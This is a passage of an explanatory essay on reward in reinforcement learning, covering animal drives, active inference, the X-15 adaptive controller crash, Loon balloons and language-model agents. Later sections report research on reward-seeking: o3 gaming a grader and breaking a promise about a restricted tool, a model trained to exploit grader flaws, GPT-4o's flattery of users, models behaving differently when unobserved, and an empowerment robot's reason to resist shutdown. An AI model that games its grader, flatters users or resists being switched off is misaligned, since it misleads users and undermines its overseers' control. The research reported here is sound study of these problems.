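| 18 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is a large reward for a hungry animal and a punishment for a full one. Its value also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal with 10 units of energy is also 10 units short of water, the meal reduces the drive only from 141 to 106, so it is worth 35 instead of 64.

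This is still reward maximisation. If the state includes the condition of the body, r is an ordinary Markov reward given by a formula that never changes. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising it is equivalent to keeping the body close to its set point, as long as the animal discounts the future. In discrete steps, the discounted sum of rewards is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

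The animal can't change D₀, its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives small. If γ is 1, all the drives cancel except the first and the last, so an animal that nearly starves gets the same total reward as one that never goes hungry, provided they start and end with the same drives.

The theory also explains why animals, unlike a simple thermostat, act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Their body temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early reduced its total deviation from the set point.

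Homeostatic learning helps with changes in the body, because the agent doesn't have to relearn what food is worth each time it gets hungry. The agent still faces the usual difficulties of learning where the food is. Homeostatic learning also doesn't fully solve the reward paradox, because something still has to supply the set points. Juechems and Summerfield concede that drives don't explain everything, since animals go on eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and people eat dessert when they are full.

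### Active inference

Keramati and Gutkin mention that drive can be interpreted as *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state. For example, if an animal's temperature normally follows a bell curve around 38 degrees, surprise grows with the square of the deviation, like the drive in the table. *Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, builds on this idea. In this theory, an organism has a model of the states it expects to be in and acts to make those expectations come true, without a separate reward signal.

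Critics ask why an organism that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and others reply that surprise depends on the organism's model. If an animal expects to be warm and fed, its states become more surprising as it starves in the dark. This answers the objection by treating the animal's preferences as probabilities, but the theory must still explain where those probabilities come from, just as a reward-based theory must explain the origin of rewards.

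To choose between plans, the agent compares their *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms:

G = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s)) + Σ q(s) H(o | s)

The first term, *risk*, measures how far the distribution of states the plan would lead to, q, differs from the preferred distribution, p. The second, *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty H about what the agent would observe in those states. Suppose an animal whose preferred distribution gives safety a probability of 0.9 can choose among four places. One is a thicket, where it hears rustling half the time whether or not a predator is near. In the other three, it can see what is there.

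| Place | Chance of safety | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Open field | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Burrow | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Ledge | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The animal picks the ledge because that plan has the lowest expected free energy (G), whereas an agent rewarded for safety would pick the burrow. An active inference agent tries to match a preferred distribution of outcomes, so a plan is penalised for being safer than preferred. Similarly, an animal that matches its choices to reward probabilities sometimes presses the button that is less likely to be rewarded.

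The difference disappears if the preferences are strong enough. A reward r can be translated into preferences by making p(s) proportional to e^(βr(s)). Risk then equals a constant, minus β times the expected reward, minus the entropy of q, so only the reward matters when β is large. For example, if the animal prefers safety with a probability of 0.999, G is 0.001 for the burrow and 0.37 for the ledge.

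Lancelot Da Costa, Friston and colleagues worked out when the two theories agree in this limit of strong preferences, for a finite Markov decision process with a visible state. The standard form of active inference chooses the actions given by the Bellman equation when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further. A recursive form, which accounts for how the agent will respond to later observations, agrees with the Bellman equation over any finite number of steps.

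An advantage of active inference is that the agent avoids ambiguous situations without the designer adding a bonus, though dual control also derives informative actions from an ordinary cost function. Juechems and Summerfield wrote in 2019 that methods based purely on reducing surprise or gaining information had not yet produced complex behaviour in dynamic environments like the natural world.

### An agent that preserves its options

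The *self-preserving agent*, a theoretical design, has no reward signal and no preferred distribution. It has a simulated physiology, which includes states it can't leave, such as death by starvation. It chooses goals by their effect on its *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much its actions can influence its future state. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A charged robot that can get to any of 16 rooms has an empowerment of 4 bits. If a locked door cuts off half the rooms, it has 3 bits, and if its battery is flat, it has none. A robot designed this way therefore keeps its battery charged, even though it isn't penalised for running flat.

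A modified Bellman equation predicts where and when each policy will end, and what will happen to the agent's body or possessions in the meantime. Unlike a plain sum of rewards, it can represent limits, such as a purse that holds at most 999 coins. A reward maximiser can also account for such limits if its state includes the purse.

The design shows that an agent can preserve itself without an external reward. But the agent still maximises a single number, and a designer could give it the gain in empowerment as a reward. It also needs a correct model of the dynamics to calculate its options. Empowerment doesn't depend on what the options are for, so such a robot has no reason to collect cans. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then have no options.

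### Foraging with an outdated map

A fixed goal can be enough if the agent keeps revising how to reach it. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulated an animal that crosses a grid with barriers every day to get from its home to food. It sees only the neighbouring squares, and it estimates its position by counting its steps, which sometimes go wrong. Some barriers move overnight. If a tenth move each night, about 48 per cent of those on a map are still in place a week later.

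The simplest agents mixed random moves with moves towards the smell of food. More sophisticated ones remembered what they had seen in each place, updated the probability that it was still there, and planned a route on the resulting map. They replanned if a barrier blocked the route. On large grids with many barriers, the best of these agents needed less than a twentieth as many steps as the simplest ones. The advantage depended on the barriers not moving too fast and the agent not getting too lost.

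No single strategy was reliable. Planning doesn't help when the agent doesn't know where the food is, and following the smell can lead into a dead end, so the successful agents switched between searching and planning. Madani and colleagues ignored the cost of computation and built in much of what the agent knew about space. Their result supports using models that the agent keeps up to date, but the agent's goal never changed.

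### Rewards that evolve

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let the goals of a simulated population change. Its creatures, called Ents, eat plants, reproduce and die after at most about 200 seconds. They all share one neural network, which learns continuously by PPO. At the start, an Ent receives a reward of 1 for each offspring, −1 for dying early, 0.3 per unit of food and 0.3 for each coin it picks up. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to well over 100. At a constant supply of 50 or more, Ents with a fixed policy always died out.

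In some runs, mothers pass on modified rewards. A mother compares the reward she has received from each source with the amount expected for her lineage by her age. Her offspring inherit a slightly higher reward for that source if she has received more than expected, and a slightly lower one if she has received less. Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring, so a high reward for coins spreads less. The table shows how many populations survived.

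| Condition | Coins increase faster | Coins increase more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued learning, inherited rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| The same, with bodies that also evolve | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

With fixed rewards, learning only delayed the collapse. When rewards were inherited but bodies did not evolve, the average reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for a coin rose to the maximum of 1, even in a population that had never encountered them and started with a reward of almost zero. When the coins were a strong poison and their supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died out before their rewards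 could adapt.

These results show that selection can repair a bad reward, but not that every fixed reward would have failed. Bailey deliberately set the reward for coins too high. A reward of zero would have protected the Ents from the coins, though it would also have removed their reason to collect vitamins. Even under the original rewards, Ents could have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but the network didn't learn this in time, so part of the failure was in learning. Each Ent still pursues a reward, and the inherited changes only adjust the weights of items on a list that Bailey wrote.

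### Survival as a minimum standard

Bailey's Ents have no instruction to keep their population alive. Those that behave well enough to reproduce pass on their rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that evolution in general applies such a *minimal criterion*, survival to reproductive age, rather than seeking a maximum. Birds evolved flight, vision and hearing together, although nothing scored these abilities separately or added up the scores. The paper connects this with satisficing, and recommends algorithms in which candidates compete only with others in the same niche. These algorithms keep a variety of adequate solutions, some of which may be useful if the environment changes. In one such algorithm, adding limited resources to the criterion markedly improved the solutions.

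Competition weakens the contrast between meeting a minimum standard for survival and maximising. Suppose two lineages both meet the standard, but one leaves 10 per cent more offspring per generation. After 50 generations, its size relative to the other will have grown about 117-fold. If the two compete for the same limited food, the less fertile lineage will probably disappear even though it meets the standard. A minimum standard preserves variety only if something else, such as separate niches, protects the less fertile lineages.

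Selection also needs a population, but a robot has only one life. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* suggests that patterns of activity within one brain might copy themselves, vary and compete, which would allow something like evolution within a lifetime. It describes such mechanisms in real brains as still hypothetical.

### From organisms to designs

Animals show that a physical system can keep learning in a changing world without anyone sending it a reward, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular design. Probability matching, for example, has several explanations that each fit some of the data. An engineer who copied the behaviour without knowing its cause could build a robot that wins 58 per cent of the time when always choosing the better option would win 70 per cent.

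What works for an animal may also be wrong for a machine, because evolution favours whatever leaves descendants. The owner of a can-collecting robot may want it to risk a flat battery when cans are plentiful, and will want to be able to switch it off. An engineer with one expensive robot can't improve it by Bailey's method, which let whole populations fail.

Evolved rewards can also become outdated. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which gives them no energy. A taste for sweetness reliably leads animals to food only where sweet things are nourishing. Elsewhere, an animal that relies on it has the same problem as a robot whose designer rewarded the wrong thing.

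## Systems in use: aircraft, balloons and language-model agents

Engineers have deployed agents that adjust themselves as they run and agents whose policy stays fixed after training. The X-15 rocket plane had a flight controller that retuned itself in the air. Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from balloons, steered its fleet with a policy learned in simulation. Developers now train language-model agents partly by reward, then mostly run them with fixed weights.

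### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and an average flight then lasted about 12 minutes. The aircraft could climb out of the atmosphere and fall back in during that time, so the same tail movement might turn it sharply at one moment and do almost nothing at another. In the linear-quadratic example, this would be like b falling almost to zero and recovering within minutes.

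Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers with fixed gains, and the third had the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 converted the pilot's command into a desired rate of rotation and moved the tail in proportion to the difference between the desired and actual rates. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the command more closely, but too high a gain makes the control loop oscillate. The MH-96 was therefore meant to stay at the *critical gain*, where the loop just begins to oscillate.

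Thompson and Welsh describe the mechanism in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970). A filter isolated signals near the loop's natural frequency, and a circuit measured their strength. A motor lowered the gain when the oscillation was stronger than a fixed reference and raised it when the oscillation was weaker. Ideally, the gain doubled whenever the tail became half as effective, so the aircraft always responded the same way. The designers needed neither airspeed measurements nor an accurate model of the aerodynamics. The slight oscillation continuously tested the loop, much like the probing in dual control.

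The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. It had only two lasting failures, and a pilot noticed only one of them. Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the other two aircraft in most phases of flight, even though the other two responded differently at different speeds and altitudes. NASA's explanation is that oscillations died out quickly enough with either controller, and pilots didn't care whether they always did so at the same rate.

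The adaptive aircraft was better in thin air. During re-entry, its high gain damped most of the swinging before the air thickened and the forces on the aircraft grew. In the NASA report, a pilot calls it "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, but also credits features unrelated to adaptation, such as an autopilot that held the aircraft's attitude and a single stick for both the tail and the small steering rockets. Thompson and Welsh point out that a fixed-gain controller could have had an autopilot too. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptation.

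A simulator test has a similar weakness, because it compared the MH-96 with no assistance rather than with a well-designed fixed gain. Engineers changed the simulated X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. This is good evidence that the controller tolerated a wrong model.

In practice, the gain was seldom at its critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could all produce signals at the frequency the filter let through, causing the controller to lower the gain unnecessarily. It was more dangerous when the gain rose too high, which could happen when slack in the mechanical linkages hid the oscillation or a large command saturated the electronics and masked it. On two flights, the excessive gain made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and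 roll, and the pitch commands were using their full range of movement.

### The fatal flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the adaptive X-15 to a planned altitude of 250,000 feet when an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The table combines the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) with Thompson and Welsh's account.

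| Time | What happened | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wing-tip experiment begins to arc, and noise spreads through the electrical system | Inadequately tested equipment |
| 10:31 to 10:33 | The noise holds the gains down, and the steering rockets stay off for most of the time above the atmosphere | Controller |
| 10:31 to 10:33 | Adams reports warning lights, but ground control keeps telling him that the flight looks good | Ground control |
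| 10:33:05 | Adams takes manual control of the rockets and turns the nose further off course | Display with two modes, high workload |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin | Result of the earlier problems |
| 10:34:37 | After the spin, the tail begins to swing back and forth at its maximum speed | Controller |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up | Result of the swinging |

The controller contributed twice. Its designers had used the gain to judge how thin the air was, so the MH-96 switched the steering rockets on when the average gain reached 90 per cent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 per cent. On this flight, electrical noise lowered the gain even though there was almost no air. The rockets switched off when the tail could barely steer the aircraft, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

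The second contribution came after the spin. Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so the gain had risen to its maximum. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the gain in pitch should have dropped, but it stayed too high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll, and the resulting forces broke up the aircraft.

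The original accident board paid much attention to the pilot. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and installing a heading indicator in the control room. Barshi and colleagues later found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. They trace the accident to management's failure to require environmental testing of experimental equipment. They also judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it saw clear signs of trouble, and conclude that the oscillation the MH-96 induced destroyed the aircraft. Adams could probably have prevented it by switching off the controller when he took over the rockets, as he was supposed to.

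Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar conclusion about the controller. The mechanical linkages, slow actuators and shared tail surfaces all played a part, but Thompson and Welsh write that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. The controller worked as designed, but the design had not allowed for this combination of conditions.

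The crash was the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). One accident is too few to show whether such controllers are more dangerous. The X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96, so there was about a one-in-three chance that the programme's only fatal accident would involve the MH-96 even if the type of controller made no difference. The case against it therefore depends on the reconstruction of how its gains behaved.

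A better adaptation rule might have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduce the conditions of the accident in a detailed simulation and argue that a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability would have flown safely. But such a proof covers only the conditions its designers specify, and nobody had thought to specify those involved in the accident. NASA did not give up on adaptation, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15.

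Thompson and Welsh doubted that the X-15 had needed an adaptive controller. Fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and where one gain wasn't enough, engineers could use *gain scheduling*, which means preparing several gains and switching between them according to flight conditions. The schedule is a fixed policy, but the gain changes in flight because flight conditions are part of the policy's input.

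### Balloons that learned from many winds

Loon's balloons used a much more elaborate fixed policy of this kind. A stratospheric balloon has no engine to push it sideways, so to stay near the people it serves, it has to rise or sink into a layer where the wind is blowing the right way. Wind forecasts contain errors, and the balloon can measure the wind only at its own location.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues describe the controller in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020). They trained it in a simulator with *data augmentation*, adding random variations to recorded winds so that it encountered many more patterns than the records contained. Its policy did not change once the balloons were in the air. Engineers had previously written the navigation procedures by hand, according to Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep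 Reinforcement Learning*. As far as Loon knew, the learned controller was the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

Variety in training can replace learning in flight. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two layers of wind, which always blow in opposite directions at 10 kilometres an hour. In summer the upper wind blows towards the east, and in winter it blows towards the west. A policy trained only on summer winds can succeed with the rule "if you are west of the station, go up". In winter, a balloon that starts 30 kilometres west of the station and follows this rule will be 60 kilometres away after three hours. A policy trained on both seasons has to use the wind measurements to choose whichever layer is blowing towards the station, because the summer rule fails in winter. It then works all year without any change to its weights.

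The designer has in effect enlarged the state, as defenders of the optimal policy recommend, and has shown the agent enough examples to learn to use the larger state. The method works if the designer can simulate the relevant changes in advance and the agent can tell from its observations which one has occurred. If the balloons' altitude pumps weakened with age but the simulator always assumed new pumps, training on varied winds would not prepare the agent for the weaker pumps.

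Bellemare and colleagues tested the policy in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, where it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm. This is stronger evidence than the X-15's record because the two controllers flew in the same experiment, so an easier season cannot explain the policy's better results. The result shows that varied training was enough to beat a good hand-written controller. Both controllers were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a policy that kept learning in flight would have done better.

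The policy also had little time to become outdated, because Loon closed in 2021 after years of costly development (Kowatek, *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies*). Researchers can still work on the problem in the simulated environment that Greaves and Castro released for testing other learning methods (*The Balloon Learning Environment*, 2022).

### Language-model agents with fixed weights

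A language-model agent is a language model that can act, for example by running programs, editing files or searching the web. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) outlines how developers train one. The model first learns to predict text from the web. It then trains on worked examples of reasoning, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for the result. Lambert puts the number of different task environments at about a million, and the largest runs use more than 10,000 graphics processors for weeks.

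The last stage, reinforcement learning, used to be a small addition and now often takes more computation than the first stage, text prediction. For the model Beam, the developer used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of text prediction and about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning took about 1.7 times as much processor time.

After release, a language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed until the developer brings out a new version, and the agent adapts through its context and notes. If a company has renamed the command that runs its software tests, for example, the agent can try the old command, read the error message, find the new name in a configuration file and carry on. It can also write the new name in a notes file and read it at the start of the next session, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights.

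Harutyunyan and colleagues used note-taking as an example of behaviour that is hard to learn from reward alone. Language models avoid much of this difficulty, probably because they were trained on a great deal of text by people who keep notes. Their success therefore shows that reward works well on a model that has already learned from human behaviour, but not that reward alone produces such abilities.

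An agent with fixed weights can use only as much experience as fits into its context or as it finds in its notes, and a wrong note can mislead it in every later session. Fixed weights also don't prevent an agent from pursuing a metric. If an agent writes posts for a company, sees how many clicks each one gets and revises the next accordingly, the posts may become more and more sensational without any training.

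The results so far are strong evidence for training on reward and then fixing the policy. The research organisation METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

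Progress is greatest where a computer can check the answer and supply a reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if much of the progress comes from reward, since designers find it hard to reward a quality they can't measure.

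These measurements are less informative about changing environments. Each METR task has a beginning and an end, so a high score shows that an agent can cope with a new problem, but not that it would still do well after two years in a company whose software, customers and staff had changed. The training method also lacks a comparison group, because the leading agents have similar training histories and nobody has spent as much computation on an agent that never stops learning.

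### Whether agents learn to pursue the reward itself

An agent trained on reward may have learned to do what its designers wanted or whatever earns reward. The two look the same as long as the *grader*, the program or model that assigns the reward, rewards what the designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

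Simply telling a model what its grader likes is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For example, the documents given to one copy of a model imply that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the language Python), while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. A second copy trains on documents that imply the reverse. Both copies then write programs, and the measure is

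grader gap = (comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (comprehensions when the developer likes them),

where each term is a percentage. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If both use them 55 per cent of the time, the gap is zero, and a model that sides with the developer has a negative gap. The second copy is essential. With only one, a rise in comprehensions might mean merely that the documents had drawn attention to them, or that the model had assumed its users would like them too.

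Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included reinforcement learning but no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed much closer to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same happened in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that required it. The late version's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

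Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a research organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its graders. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A model based on Kimi K2.5, which had a weaker tendency to exploit such flaws, showed a much smaller increase.

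The trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) was a first attempt to find it elsewhere. It repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results may be compatible, because Olmo probably had much less of this training than o3, but training on reward clearly does not always produce reward-seeking.

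Varied training, which worked well for the balloons, might in theory encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that treats a model's habits as traits that become more or less common during training and measures the pressures that cause the change. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

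A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a trait appears in 10 per cent of a model's attempts, and attempts with the trait earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the odds of the trait are multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 per round. Now compare a trick that works in only one environment with the general habit of working out what the grader wants:

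| Ten rounds of training | Share of attempts with the local trick | Share with the general habit |
|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 92% | 92% |
| One in each of ten environments | 15% | 92% |

Training in varied environments limits tricks that work in only one of them, but it does not limit general habits, whether reward-seeking or careful reading of the user's request. Reward-seeking earns more than honest effort only where the grader is wrong, and elsewhere the two earn the same. If 95 of 100 environments have perfect graders and the other 5 have graders that give reward-seeking attempts 0.8 and honest ones 0.5, one round in each environment multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.6⁵, or about 10. If reward-seeking starts at 10 per cent of attempts, it rises to 54 per cent.

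This difference between balloons and language models comes from the reward. A balloon's reward depends on its distance from the station, which the simulator computes exactly, so a policy that pursues the reward in every kind of wind does what its owner wants. A language model's grader only estimates what people want, so the danger of reward-seeking is that the model succeeds in maximising a reward that does not quite match the goal. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader would leave a problem, because a model that behaves well to please a grader may behave differently when it believes it is not being graded.

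### Products that learn from live use

A few products do update their models' weights based on users' behaviour. One is Tab, a feature of the coding tool Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trains Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions to it and uses them to train the next. Cursor said releasing a version and collecting the data took about two hours.

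Cursor gave an example of a reward for this purpose: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. A higher acceptance rate is partly a consequence of staying silent more often. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept about 30 of those too. On these figures, the benefit is fewer interruptions, not more accepted suggestions.

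OpenAI had a worse result in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said that the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's staff assembled the update and released it as a whole, so this wasn't continuous learning, but it shows what can happen when live users' reactions become part of the reward.

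OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. A comparison group helps distinguish the update's effects from general trends, but it can't reveal harm that the chosen measure doesn't capture. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements looked good.

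A company would have to keep a frozen copy of its model in service to find out whether continued learning helps. Suppose users accept 30 per cent of a model's suggestions in January and 36 per cent in June, after five months of updates. The updates might have caused the improvement, but users might also have learned which suggestions to trust or moved on to easier work. If the company had kept a random tenth of its users on the January version and those users' acceptance rate had risen to 35 per cent, the updates would account for only one of the six points. If their rate had instead fallen to 25 per cent because the software they work with had changed, the updates would account for 11 points. Cursor's published figures compare a new model with its predecessor, so they don't separate the effect of learning continuously from the effect of training on more and better data.
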